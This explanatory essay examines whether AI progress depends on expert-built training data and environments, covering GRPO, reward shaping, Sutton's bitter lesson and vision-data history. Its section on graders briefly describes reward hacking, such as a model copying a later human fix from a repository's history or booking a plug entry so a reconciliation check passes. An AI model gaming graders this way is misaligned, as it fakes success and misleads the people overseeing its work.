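# Does AI progress depend on human-built training data and environments? Expert labor and the bitter lesson

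## What expert data and training environments are, and what is in dispute

Expert data consists of the demonstrations, questions, answers, judgments and grading criteria that paid specialists produce to train AI models. Training environments are software settings, such as a copy of a code repository or a cloned spreadsheet program, where a model practises tasks and receives scores. AI labs buy large amounts of both, from doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers and from companies that build simulated workplaces. At Scale AI, a large supplier, nearly half of new data projects involve training environments.

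Researchers disagree about what this trade means. The usual explanation for recent progress is scale: bigger models, more text, and more chips. That explanation omits something important if the newest abilities come from exercises that people wrote by hand, one skill at a time, but it omits very little if the exercises are just another input that money can buy. The answer depends largely on how laboratories train language models and what people do at each stage.

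### Where human work enters training

Laboratories begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This is called self-supervised learning because the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The human contribution is huge but mostly accidental, since people wrote the web for other reasons. The paid judgment comes from engineers, who decide which text to keep. Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that researchers spent roughly 2019 to 2023 scraping more pages, and then began to compose their training mixes deliberately. Cleaning reduced one widely used web scrape from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes.

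In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, a person writes or records a good response to a request, such as a worked proof or the steps for building a financial model, and the laboratory trains the model to reproduce it token by token. Each example takes expert time. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose, as the research group Forethought notes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

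Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of an example answer. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The expert sets the task and specifies what counts as done, but does not have to show how to do it. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at laboratories and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, point out that fine-tuning can use a single good example, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality. Laboratories also reuse successful attempts as fine-tuning examples, so demonstrations need not come from people.

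*DeepSeekMath* (2024) took one fairly small model through all these stages. After pretraining and fine-tuning, the model solved 46.8% of MATH, a set of competition-level problems. Reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each, raised the figure to 51.7%. Those questions came from the fine-tuning set, so the last stage added practice on human material that the team already had.

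### The parts of a task

Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug in an open-source program. The environment is the set of actions the model may take and the software context that determines their effects, which here includes an operating system, a terminal and a copy of the code at one saved version, or commit. A task is a prompt with a goal ("the program crashes on an empty file; fix it") and a starting state inside the environment, paired with a grader. The grader here is a set of tests hidden from the model. Some tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others already pass and must still pass, so that a repair that breaks something else doesn't count as a success. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the request to declaring the job finished, and the task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

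*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a training set of this kind from Surge AI, the data vendor that employs both authors. Each task pairs a real repository with a change request written by an expert, and a rollout is rewarded only if every hidden test passes in a fresh copy of the software. The repository also contains a good deal of programmers' work that Surge did not have to commission.

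An environment can also be a clone of a spreadsheet program. One task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, with a grader that compares the result to a reference solution. According to Barber and Denain, a single clone can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of the human effort behind them.

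Much professional work has no test suite. For this work, experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or model uses to score answers that have no single correct form. In one of Mehta and Chen's datasets, the reward is (c + 0.5a) / 1.5, where c is the share of criteria met and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, and one that meets all ten scores 1. Another language model judges the answers, so the expert writes the criteria once and the judge can apply them to any number of rollouts.

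Any grader can have flaws that let a model earn a high score without doing what the task intended, which is called reward hacking. In the bug example, a model might search the repository's history for a later commit that contains a human programmer's fix. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. Fixing the flaws takes many rounds of checking.

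### What a group of attempts teaches

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the update rule that many laboratories now build on. The model makes several rollouts at the same task, and GRPO compares each one's score with the group's average.

Suppose a model tries to fix the bug in eight rollouts and two pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each rollout's reward gives its advantage, which is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for a success and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for a failure. Training makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The original rule also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed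 dropping the division because it biases the optimization, and Mehta and Chen train without it.

If all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The advantages are also zero if all eight pass, because the mean is then 1. In both cases the weights do not change, even though the laboratory has paid for eight rollouts.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the update. If k of G rollouts succeed, the original GRPO rule takes the difference between the average direction that favours the successes and the average direction that favours the failures, and multiplies it by √(k(G − k)) / G. With eight rollouts, that multiplier is 0.433 for two successes, peaks at 0.5 for four, and is zero if all fail or all succeed. If the true pass rate is p, the probability that all rollouts in a group fail or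 all succeed is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, that is 85% with eight rollouts but only 27% with 64. This helps explain a rule of thumb among the people Barber and Denain interviewed, who want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, 44% of groups of eight attempts would provide no training signal because all eight would succeed or all eight would fail. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full.

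A task's training value depends on the model. A model can learn from a task it sometimes completes, but stops learning from it once it always succeeds. This makes the curriculum important. A curriculum is the choice and order of training tasks, usually matched to what the learner can almost do. One of Barber and Denain's sources suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and retiring a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. As the model improves, people or automated systems have to supply harder tasks.

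### Two views of the same practice

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He argued that building in knowledge helps at first, but the gains later plateau and it can even hold back progress.

On the hand-engineering view, heavy use of expert data and custom environments shows that recent progress depends on human-crafted inputs as well as scale. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, called the practice a "large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". To build expert systems, which were prominent in the 1980s, engineers turned specialists' rules into code, whereas today's specialists supply worked examples. Millidge's main example is a pair of open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3, which have nearly the same design but very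 different abilities. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much better targeted at the skills people measure. On this view, a system that needs so much tailored material still lacks the core of learning that a general intelligence must have. Millidge argues from experience in the field and gives no measurements.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, training them to use Excel beforehand would be pointless, yet laboratories were paying for such training. He considered a reasonable reply, that training a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. He accepted this for browsers and terminals but thought that most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge, which no supplier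 can train into a model ahead of time.

The purchasable-input view starts from the same facts but holds that using expert data and environments does not count against scaling, because they grow with spending, as chips and electricity do. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that better environments were already part of the trend in AI progress, since that trend had always been the sum of many hard-won advances. It also argued that a laboratory willing to spend a twentieth of its budget on environments could buy them in very large numbers, and it expected methods of building them to improve, so that each dollar would buy more. Expert knowledge goes into the practice material, while the learning rule stays general. The calculation with eight rollouts, for example, is the same whether the task involves a bug or a pivot table. The two camps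 disagree on the harder question of whether setting the goal and the grader already amounts to building in human knowledge.

Arguments on both sides prove less than they seem to. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued in *Sweatshop data is over* that experts' tacit knowledge had become the bottleneck to progress. They noted that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, used more computing power than the language model GPT-3 but could only play Go. This is good evidence that training material matters, but weak evidence that specialists must make it, since GPT-3 learned mostly from scraped text. The three also have a commercial interest in the claim, because their company, Mechanize, sells environments. *Ring-Zero* (2026) suggests that larger models need less human design. Its researchers needed a hand-designed reward to get a model of 104 billion parameters to structure its reasoning and check its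 own answers, but found the reward redundant at a trillion parameters. That reward coached the model in how to reason, however, and reinforcement learning still needs problems and some way to score them.

### What each view predicts

If the hand-engineering view is right, the human hours needed per unit of capability should stay level or rise, because each new skill requires its own specialists and developers tackle the easy skills first. Under the purchasable-input view, total hours can rise steeply as long as each hour yields more capability as models grow and builders turn one design into many variants. Rising spending on experts is therefore consistent with both views. The ratio of hours to capability distinguishes them, but it is hard to measure because capability has no agreed unit. One substitute is the compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed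 to reach a given performance. A dataset that gets a model to the same score with a quarter of the compute has a multiplier of four.

The views also differ on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or domains that the training did not include. If skills are hand-engineered, training should mainly improve performance on tasks similar to those practiced. The purchasable-input view is compatible with weak transfer, since a rich enough buyer could cover the valuable skills one by one, but strong transfer would make this far cheaper. Forethought, which expects data shortages to slow AI progress without stopping it, judged in September 2026 that generalization from reinforcement learning still seemed fairly limited. Individual results vary. Mehta and Chen trained one copy of a model only on questions about PDF documents, and it gained 8 points on a benchmark of office automation. Another copy,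 which they trained on repository tasks, gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of much the same kind of work.

Then there is the question of who writes the tasks. If experts' tacit knowledge is the missing ingredient, models should struggle to design exercises that teach what they themselves lack. The LessWrong essay instead expected a gradual handover, with models helping people build environments well before they could do it alone. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, offer a scale for locating a training method along that path:

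- L0: people judge individual attempts.
- L1: reusable graders apply standards that came from people.
- L2: rewards no longer rest on human evaluation.
- L3: tasks and environments also arise without continued human design.
- L4: the model, its rewards and its tasks develop together, which is so far an ideal.

The ladder tracks who does the recurring work, not how much human knowledge the tools already contain, so a high rung would not by itself refute the hand-engineering view. Not everyone thinks climbing it is the best use of effort. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), which favours generating environments in bulk, concedes that people carefully designed many successful collections and that synthetic collections may teach a model the quirks of those collections.

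Historical cases can show whether earlier systems came to rely less on human material, but those systems used older methods. Spending records show the size of the inputs but not how much progress resulted. Disclosures from laboratories and vendors show where people still do the work, but only to the extent that those companies choose to share it. Economic models can estimate how far compute might substitute for labour, given assumptions about both. Controlled experiments come closest to isolating causes. Millidge proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, with compute held fixed, to see how much of the gains come from the design and how much from the data.

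## Whether stating a goal counts as building in the answer

Both camps appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay in which Sutton never defines "human knowledge". Much of their disagreement is about what the term covers, particularly whether it includes goals, labels or tests.

### Sutton's cases and Brooks's reply

Sutton thought most researchers had worked as though the computing power available to them were fixed. If it is, adding knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that can use more of it perform better. A team could in principle both add knowledge and use more computation, but Sutton argued that in practice work on one takes time from the other, researchers grow attached to their own insights, and the hand-built parts make a program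 harder to scale.

Sutton drew this conclusion from four fields. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with an estimate of who was winning, which they had learned to make by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models that did much more calculation beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learned their own features later did far better.

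In this account, builders should still supply what Sutton called meta-methods, general procedures such as search and learning that can find good approximations to a complicated world. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

Sutton did not discuss who chooses the goal. The question hardly arises in chess and Go, because the rules determine who has won and a simulator can produce games for almost nothing. In speech and vision, people had to transcribe recordings and label pictures, yet Sutton grouped learning from "huge training sets" with computation. So in his 2019 usage, a transcribed recording apparently does not count as built-in knowledge, although a rule for telling phonemes apart does. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* treats this as a loophole for handmade training material. The post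 argues that developers of symbolic AI used to write hundreds of patterns, and that developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern to suit the benchmarks they have picked.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar complaint in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He wrote that engineers had designed the front end of image-labelling networks to handle an object anywhere in the frame, and that a network would need many times more computation to learn this for itself. Sutton had already partly conceded the point by listing this design, convolution, among the few things modern vision systems still build in.

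Brooks's other example is harder to answer. A network for driverless cars classified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid that mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in most kinds of light. An engineer could build a stage that corrects for the light, or a company could label far more photographs. Brooks thought the labelling was "just as much building knowledge in", and that saying otherwise was sleight of hand.

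He was right that the work moves, but it also changes. The correction stage tells the network how to allow for the light. A labelled photograph gives the right answer for one picture, and the network has to find the correction itself. The cost is a separate matter, and there Brooks's advice to count the total cost of a solution, human ingenuity included, suits expert data well. A laboratory that replaces ten engineers with ten thousand labellers has not obviously reduced its reliance on people. (Brooks also expected slower progress in chips to make this style of AI impractical, which has aged badly.)

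### What Sutton has said since

Sutton later addressed where scores should come from in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, a former student who worked on AlphaGo. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an answer by looking at it, and prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened after the system acted. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward. They argue that prejudgement limits a model because the model cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate.

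People can still be heavily involved in a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton count exam results as a suitable signal, even though people write exams, and they also let the user set the goal. If a user asks to get fitter, a learned reward function combines heart rate, sleep and steps to suit that goal, and the user's later feedback corrects it. By this standard, the hidden tests in a bug-fixing task are fairly well grounded, because the program either runs properly or doesn't. When a language model grades a memo with a lawyer's rubric, the reward reflects the lawyer's prejudgement.

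Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more. This counts against the claim in ICLR Blogposts that people are the only possible source of high-quality data for language models, at least in subjects where a machine can check the work.

Sutton has been more skeptical of language models themselves. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel told him that people use his essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton replied that they do use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel asked why that learning could not start from a language model. Sutton said that nothing prevents it in principle but that starting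 from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, though he admitted he was speculating about why. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

Sutton was relaxed about the choice of goal. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary and could be winning for a chess player or perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He is stricter about everything below the top-level goal. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, he said that an agent must create its own sub-problems, as a baby does when it moves from toy to toy, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). His collaborator Khurram Javed extended the point to simulators in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. When the host brought up driverless-car companies that train mostly in simulation,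 Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulator and kept correcting it. He wants agents to learn from simulators that they make themselves.

On this stricter view, bought environments are a problem even if every grader only states a goal, because people still choose the exercises and build the world the model practises in. But Sutton has yet to show that the alternative works. He told the MIT audience that he had no large-scale examples because reliable continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment without damaging its old knowledge, did not yet exist. He and Javed also have a company to promote. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company aims for an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the human brain.

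### One accounting task in five forms

An objective defines which results count as success, while a solution specifies which steps to take. One way to tell them apart is to ask how many different methods could earn full marks.

One example is a bank reconciliation, the monthly job of explaining why the bank's figure for a company's cash differs from the company's own. The bank shows $52,400 and the company's ledger shows $50,150. The bank has not yet paid out a $3,000 cheque or credited a $600 deposit. The ledger is missing a $60 bank fee, and someone typed a $540 payment as $450, which is $90 too low. Adjusting for these items gives 52,400 − 3,000 + 600 = $50,000 for the bank and 50,150 − 60 − 90 = $50,000 for the ledger.

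**A hand-written program.** An accountant and an engineer write rules that match entries by amount and date, subtract unpaid cheques, add late deposits and record missing fees. If the remaining difference is divisible by nine, the program looks for two swapped digits, because swapping neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. The accountant and engineer specify the entire method, and the computer only carries it out.

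**Expert demonstrations.** The accountant records several hundred reconciliations, and a laboratory trains a model to reproduce them. Nobody has written down the rules, so the model must work out when each step applies. But it is trained to match the accountant's next step. If it reached $50,000 by a different and equally good method, the training procedure would treat each departure from the accountant's steps as an error. The accountant has supplied the method in every example, and the model has to extend it to new accounts.

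The number of criteria in a rubric is a poor guide to how much of the solution an expert has written. The accountant might award points for matching cheques before deposits, for trying the divide-by-nine test and for reaching $50,000. A model that spots the mistyped payment by reading the invoice would then lose marks for skipping the divide-by-nine test, so this rubric prescribes much of the method. An equally long rubric could award points for naming each of the four discrepancies and for reporting no false ones, and a model could earn full marks using many different methods.

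With a **shaped reward**, a program gives partial credit, such as a quarter of a point for each discrepancy the model finds. The accountant has decided how to divide the problem up, but not how to find any of the discrepancies. Partial credit helps when complete success is so rare that whole groups of attempts would otherwise score zero.

**A bare outcome check** gives a reward of 1 if the corrected ledger shows $50,000 and 0 otherwise. People have fixed the documents, the tools and the target, but left the method open. A model could also pass by booking a single $150 entry to miscellaneous expenses. To prevent that, the builder has to check the individual corrections, which requires knowing more about what a proper reconciliation contains.

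Somebody also has to know the right answer. That is easy for this task, because a program can take clean accounts, insert errors and produce thousands of variants with known solutions. Doing the same for an auditor's judgement about which customers will never pay would be much harder.

### When a bonus changes the goal

Partial credit can change which behaviour is best, as well as making the goal easier to reach. Suppose that on a harder reconciliation a cautious strategy always finds exactly three of the four discrepancies, while a bolder one finds all four in 40% of attempts and only one in the rest. Under the bare check, the cautious strategy earns 0 and the bold one earns 0.4 on average. With a quarter of a point for each discrepancy, the bold strategy averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 and the cautious one earns 0.75, so partial credit favours the strategy that never finds all four.

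Researchers call such extra rewards reward shaping and have long known about the danger. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball and may do better by collecting touches than by scoring. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalized for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start.

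Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is then the same with the bonus as without it.

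Klassen illustrates this with a cyclist on a line of four positions and γ = 1. Each move along the line earns −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100, so the direct ride earns −3 + 100 = 97. If each forward move along the line also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move earns 2 in total and a move back still earns −1. Each trip forward and back then earns 1, so the cyclist can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, a forward move still earns 2, but a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as with no bonus. The direct ride earns 97 + 9 = 106, and every other route to the goal also gains 9, so their order does not change.

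The same cancellation happens in general. Over a sequence of T moves, the intermediate Φ terms cancel in pairs, and the discounted sum of the bonuses is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the learner started and finished. Equivalently, the bonuses lower the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved that other forms of bonus don't guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

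The theorem doesn't cover the quarter points in the accounting task, because the model keeps them even when it fails. A version that obeyed the theorem would take the points back at the end of every attempt. GRPO updates the model by comparing the total scores of several rollouts at one task. With γ = 1, the version that obeyed the theorem would shift every rollout's total by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average would remove the shift, so the bonus would have no effect. Partial credit can therefore help GRPO only by giving up the theorem's guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robot learning also relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee.

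A designer can leave the goal unchanged and still build in enough human knowledge to give the learner most of the answer. If Φ(s) were the true long-run value of each state, the best action would have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the learner would only need to look one move ahead. In one grid-world experiment, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because moves succeeded about 80% of the time. The potential therefore included both the distance to the goal and the chance that a move would succeed. Müller and Kudenko (2025), though, found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much a given potential speeds up learning depends on the learner's initial estimates of its actions' values and on the rewards the task already provides.

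### How much shaping mattered for robots

Bonuses are only one way to make a task easier. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, use the term environment shaping for all the task-specific choices that help a robot learn in simulation, including what it senses, how its commands reach the motors and where it starts. They distinguish shaping from modelling, which means building the simulated robot and its surroundings. By this distinction, cloning a spreadsheet program for a language model is modelling, and giving partial credit or ordering the tasks by difficulty is shaping.

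They define shaping as a function f that turns a reference environment into a training environment. An inner optimization finds the best policy in the training environment, and an outer optimization looks for the f that produces the policy that does best in the reference environment. In practice, an engineer usually does the outer optimization by watching the robot fail, changing the shaping and training it again.

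To see how much these choices mattered, Park and colleagues took three robots from a widely used set of simulated tasks, removed one kind of shaping at a time, retrained, and tested every policy in a fully unshaped environment. The scores below are on a different scale for each robot, and higher is better.

| Shaping removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
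| Denser reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Choice of action space | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Choice of observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early end to failed attempts | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | not reported | −2,516 |

The humanoid learned nothing when it received raw observations instead of the ones the engineers had selected. The hand learned nothing without its denser reward, or when attempts continued after it had dropped the object. Some of the human choices didn't help or made the results worse, and the hand did far better with a single goal. But in most of these cases, a human decision outside the learning algorithm accounted for much of the result.

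Park and colleagues also tried to automate the engineer's work with Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 proposes shaping code and revises it over five rounds. On the four-legged robot, where a perfect score is 1, Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, about the same as the human design's 0.973. When it had to design the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196. When it also had to design the action space, GPT-4 could not produce working code.

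GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about what can be automated today. The robots' networks also began with no skills, whereas a pretrained language model often succeeds at a task occasionally before reinforcement learning starts, and so needs less shaping. The *Ring-Zero* result also suggests that shaping matters less for such models, since a hand-designed reward for reasoning became redundant at a trillion parameters. The robot figures suggest how much human design can be hidden in an environment, but they are a poor estimate of the amount in the environments that laboratories now buy.

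### Expert systems and expert data

Millidge bases the comparison with the expert systems of the 1980s on the fact that laboratories buy specialists' worked examples, close copies of familiar websites, and many recordings of people using the copies in all the common ways.

The best reply is that experts increasingly supply problems and judgments, and the model finds the method through training. An expert system could only apply the rules its builders gave it, but a model rewarded for passing hidden tests can pass them in a way no programmer had in mind. DeepSeek's researchers, in a passage Silver and Sutton quote, wrote that they gave their model "the right incentives" rather than explicitly teaching it how to solve a problem. Millidge accepts part of this, and ranks reinforcement learning with checkable answers among the few recent changes in method that had a massive effect. But Millidge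 adds that it worked partly because better data had already produced models that could earn some reward.

The reply fails for imitation data and for rubrics that spell out the steps. A banker who records each step of building a financial model has supplied the method, and a laboratory that trains on the recording stores that method in weights, much as an engineer in the 1980s would have written it as rules. If a rubric gives points for using the divide-by-nine test rather than for finding the mistyped payment, the accountant has written a procedure, and the language model grades the work by it.

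Most training mixes the two, which makes the classification harder. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model fine-tuned on worked examples, and it can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. A model that has learned one way to reconcile accounts may therefore just get better at that way, even if the grader would accept any other. This doesn't always happen. AlphaProof started from human proofs and, by Silver and Sutton's account, ended up proving theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But it had 100 million further proofs to learn from, and few professional tasks offer nearly as much cheap, reliable practice.

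The reply does not address Millidge's second objection, that covering every valuable skill with its own exercises would be slow and extremely expensive. Millidge also doubts that doing so would suddenly lead to superintelligence. This objection applies whether each exercise dictates a method or only names a goal, because someone still has to think of the exercise. Sutton's demand that agents invent their own sub-problems addresses the same weakness, as does Patel's remark in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a model able to learn on the job would make such preparation pointless. For example, a supplier of reconciliation tasks can leave the method entirely to the model, but would still have to write new tasks for payroll unless skill at reconciliation carries over or a machine can write them.

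## Historical evidence from image labels and expert Go games

The best systems in computer vision and Go once learned from large amounts of human work, and developers later found ways to use much less. Sutton used both fields as examples of the bitter lesson, and they are the obvious precedents for expecting the need for expert data to be temporary. How well they support that expectation depends on what replaced the human work.

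### Fourteen million labelled photographs

ImageNet contains 14,197,122 photographs sorted into 21,841 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers built it. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges them from general to specific, and searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. To find more pictures, they also searched with broader terms added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

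Tens of thousands of people then checked the results through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Workers read a definition and picked out the images that matched it. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample from every category, and the researchers used those votes to decide how much agreement to require for the rest. An image might need five votes to be accepted as a Burmese cat, but far fewer to be accepted as a cat of any kind. When an independent group checked a sample of categories, 99.7% of the images were correctly labeled. Even at two votes per accepted image, the workers would have made more than 28 million judgments, not counting rejected images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this "ghost work", a term from the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri.

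The project's annual contest used about 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 categories, for training. A deep neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, which convinced much of the field that such networks were the most promising approach. This famous success for learning over hand-written rules relied on a lot of paid human work.

Epoch AI later used a statistical model of about a hundred vision systems to estimate what drove progress on ImageNet. It attributed roughly 45% to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and only 10% to more data. The labels could still have been important, because the amount of training data did not grow between some of the systems, and this method attributes no progress to an input that stays constant, even an essential one.

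### Labels that nobody paid for

Companies soon wanted more labelled images than they could pay people to check. Google's JFT-300M contains 300 million images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. According to *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), software derived the labels from a mixture of web signals, nobody cleaned them by hand, and about 20% are wrong.

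*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out that people add hashtags so that others can find their pictures. The tags therefore often describe what is in the picture, though some, such as #repost, don't. The 2018 researchers still chose which hashtags to use. One list had about 1,500 that matched the 1,000 ImageNet contest categories, and the longer lists came from WordNet.

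These networks usually trained on hand-labelled images later as well. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) used this to argue that human annotation remained indispensable. But by then researchers had found two ways to do most of the training without the labels.

One was contrastive self-supervision, which two methods called MoCo and SimCLR made popular around 2020. The computer makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping different parts of it and shifting the colours. A network turns each copy into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. If i and j are copies of the same photograph, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

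−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s measures how similar two embeddings are, k runs over the matching copy and all the non-matching images, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity count.

Suppose the matching copy has a similarity of 0.8, three other photographs have similarities of 0.2, and τ is 0.5. The fraction is then e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 3e^0.4) = 4.95 / 9.43 ≈ 0.53, and the loss is about 0.64. If training lowers the other three similarities to −0.2, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. SimCLR compares each copy with the other images in the same training batch, while MoCo also keeps embeddings from recent batches for more comparisons.

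No one has to label the photographs. To match altered copies of the same photograph, the network must detect something that stays the same after cropping and colour changes, and this is often the object itself. But an engineer chose those alterations. Shifting the colours builds in the assumption that a chair is still a chair under different light, which is close to the knowledge Brooks wanted engineers to supply for stop signs.

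### What CLIP got from captions

The other way was to use captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP applies the contrastive idea to images and text. Of the N × N possible pairings in a batch of N images and their captions, training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the others. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each image has one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues first tried training the network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned far more slowly.

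CLIP can sort pictures into categories without further training. A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a whippet" for each category, and the program picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This zero-shot method was right 76.2% of the time on ImageNet, matching ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, none of which CLIP used.

This was a striking result, but labels were still useful. The best system at the time scored 88.4%. On most of the datasets Radford and colleagues tried, a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings with all the available labels did 10 to 25% better than CLIP alone. CLIP was also weak on satellite images, traffic signs and tumours in lymph nodes, presumably because the web has far fewer pictures of these with helpful captions than it has of common subjects like dogs.

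Captions are human work too, but OpenAI got them free, just as developers of language models get web text.

### The choices that remained

Someone still had to decide which captions to use. Radford and colleagues searched for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. These queries included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, common word pairs, the titles of popular articles and all the WordNet categories not already covered. They kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset. They also considered an existing collection of 100 million photographs, but only 15 million had a title or description in ordinary English. Many titles were camera-generated filenames.

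Filtering mattered enough that researchers began to study it in its own right. In DataComp, a 2023 benchmark, entrants compete to select the best training set from a shared pool of captioned web images, using a fixed training recipe.

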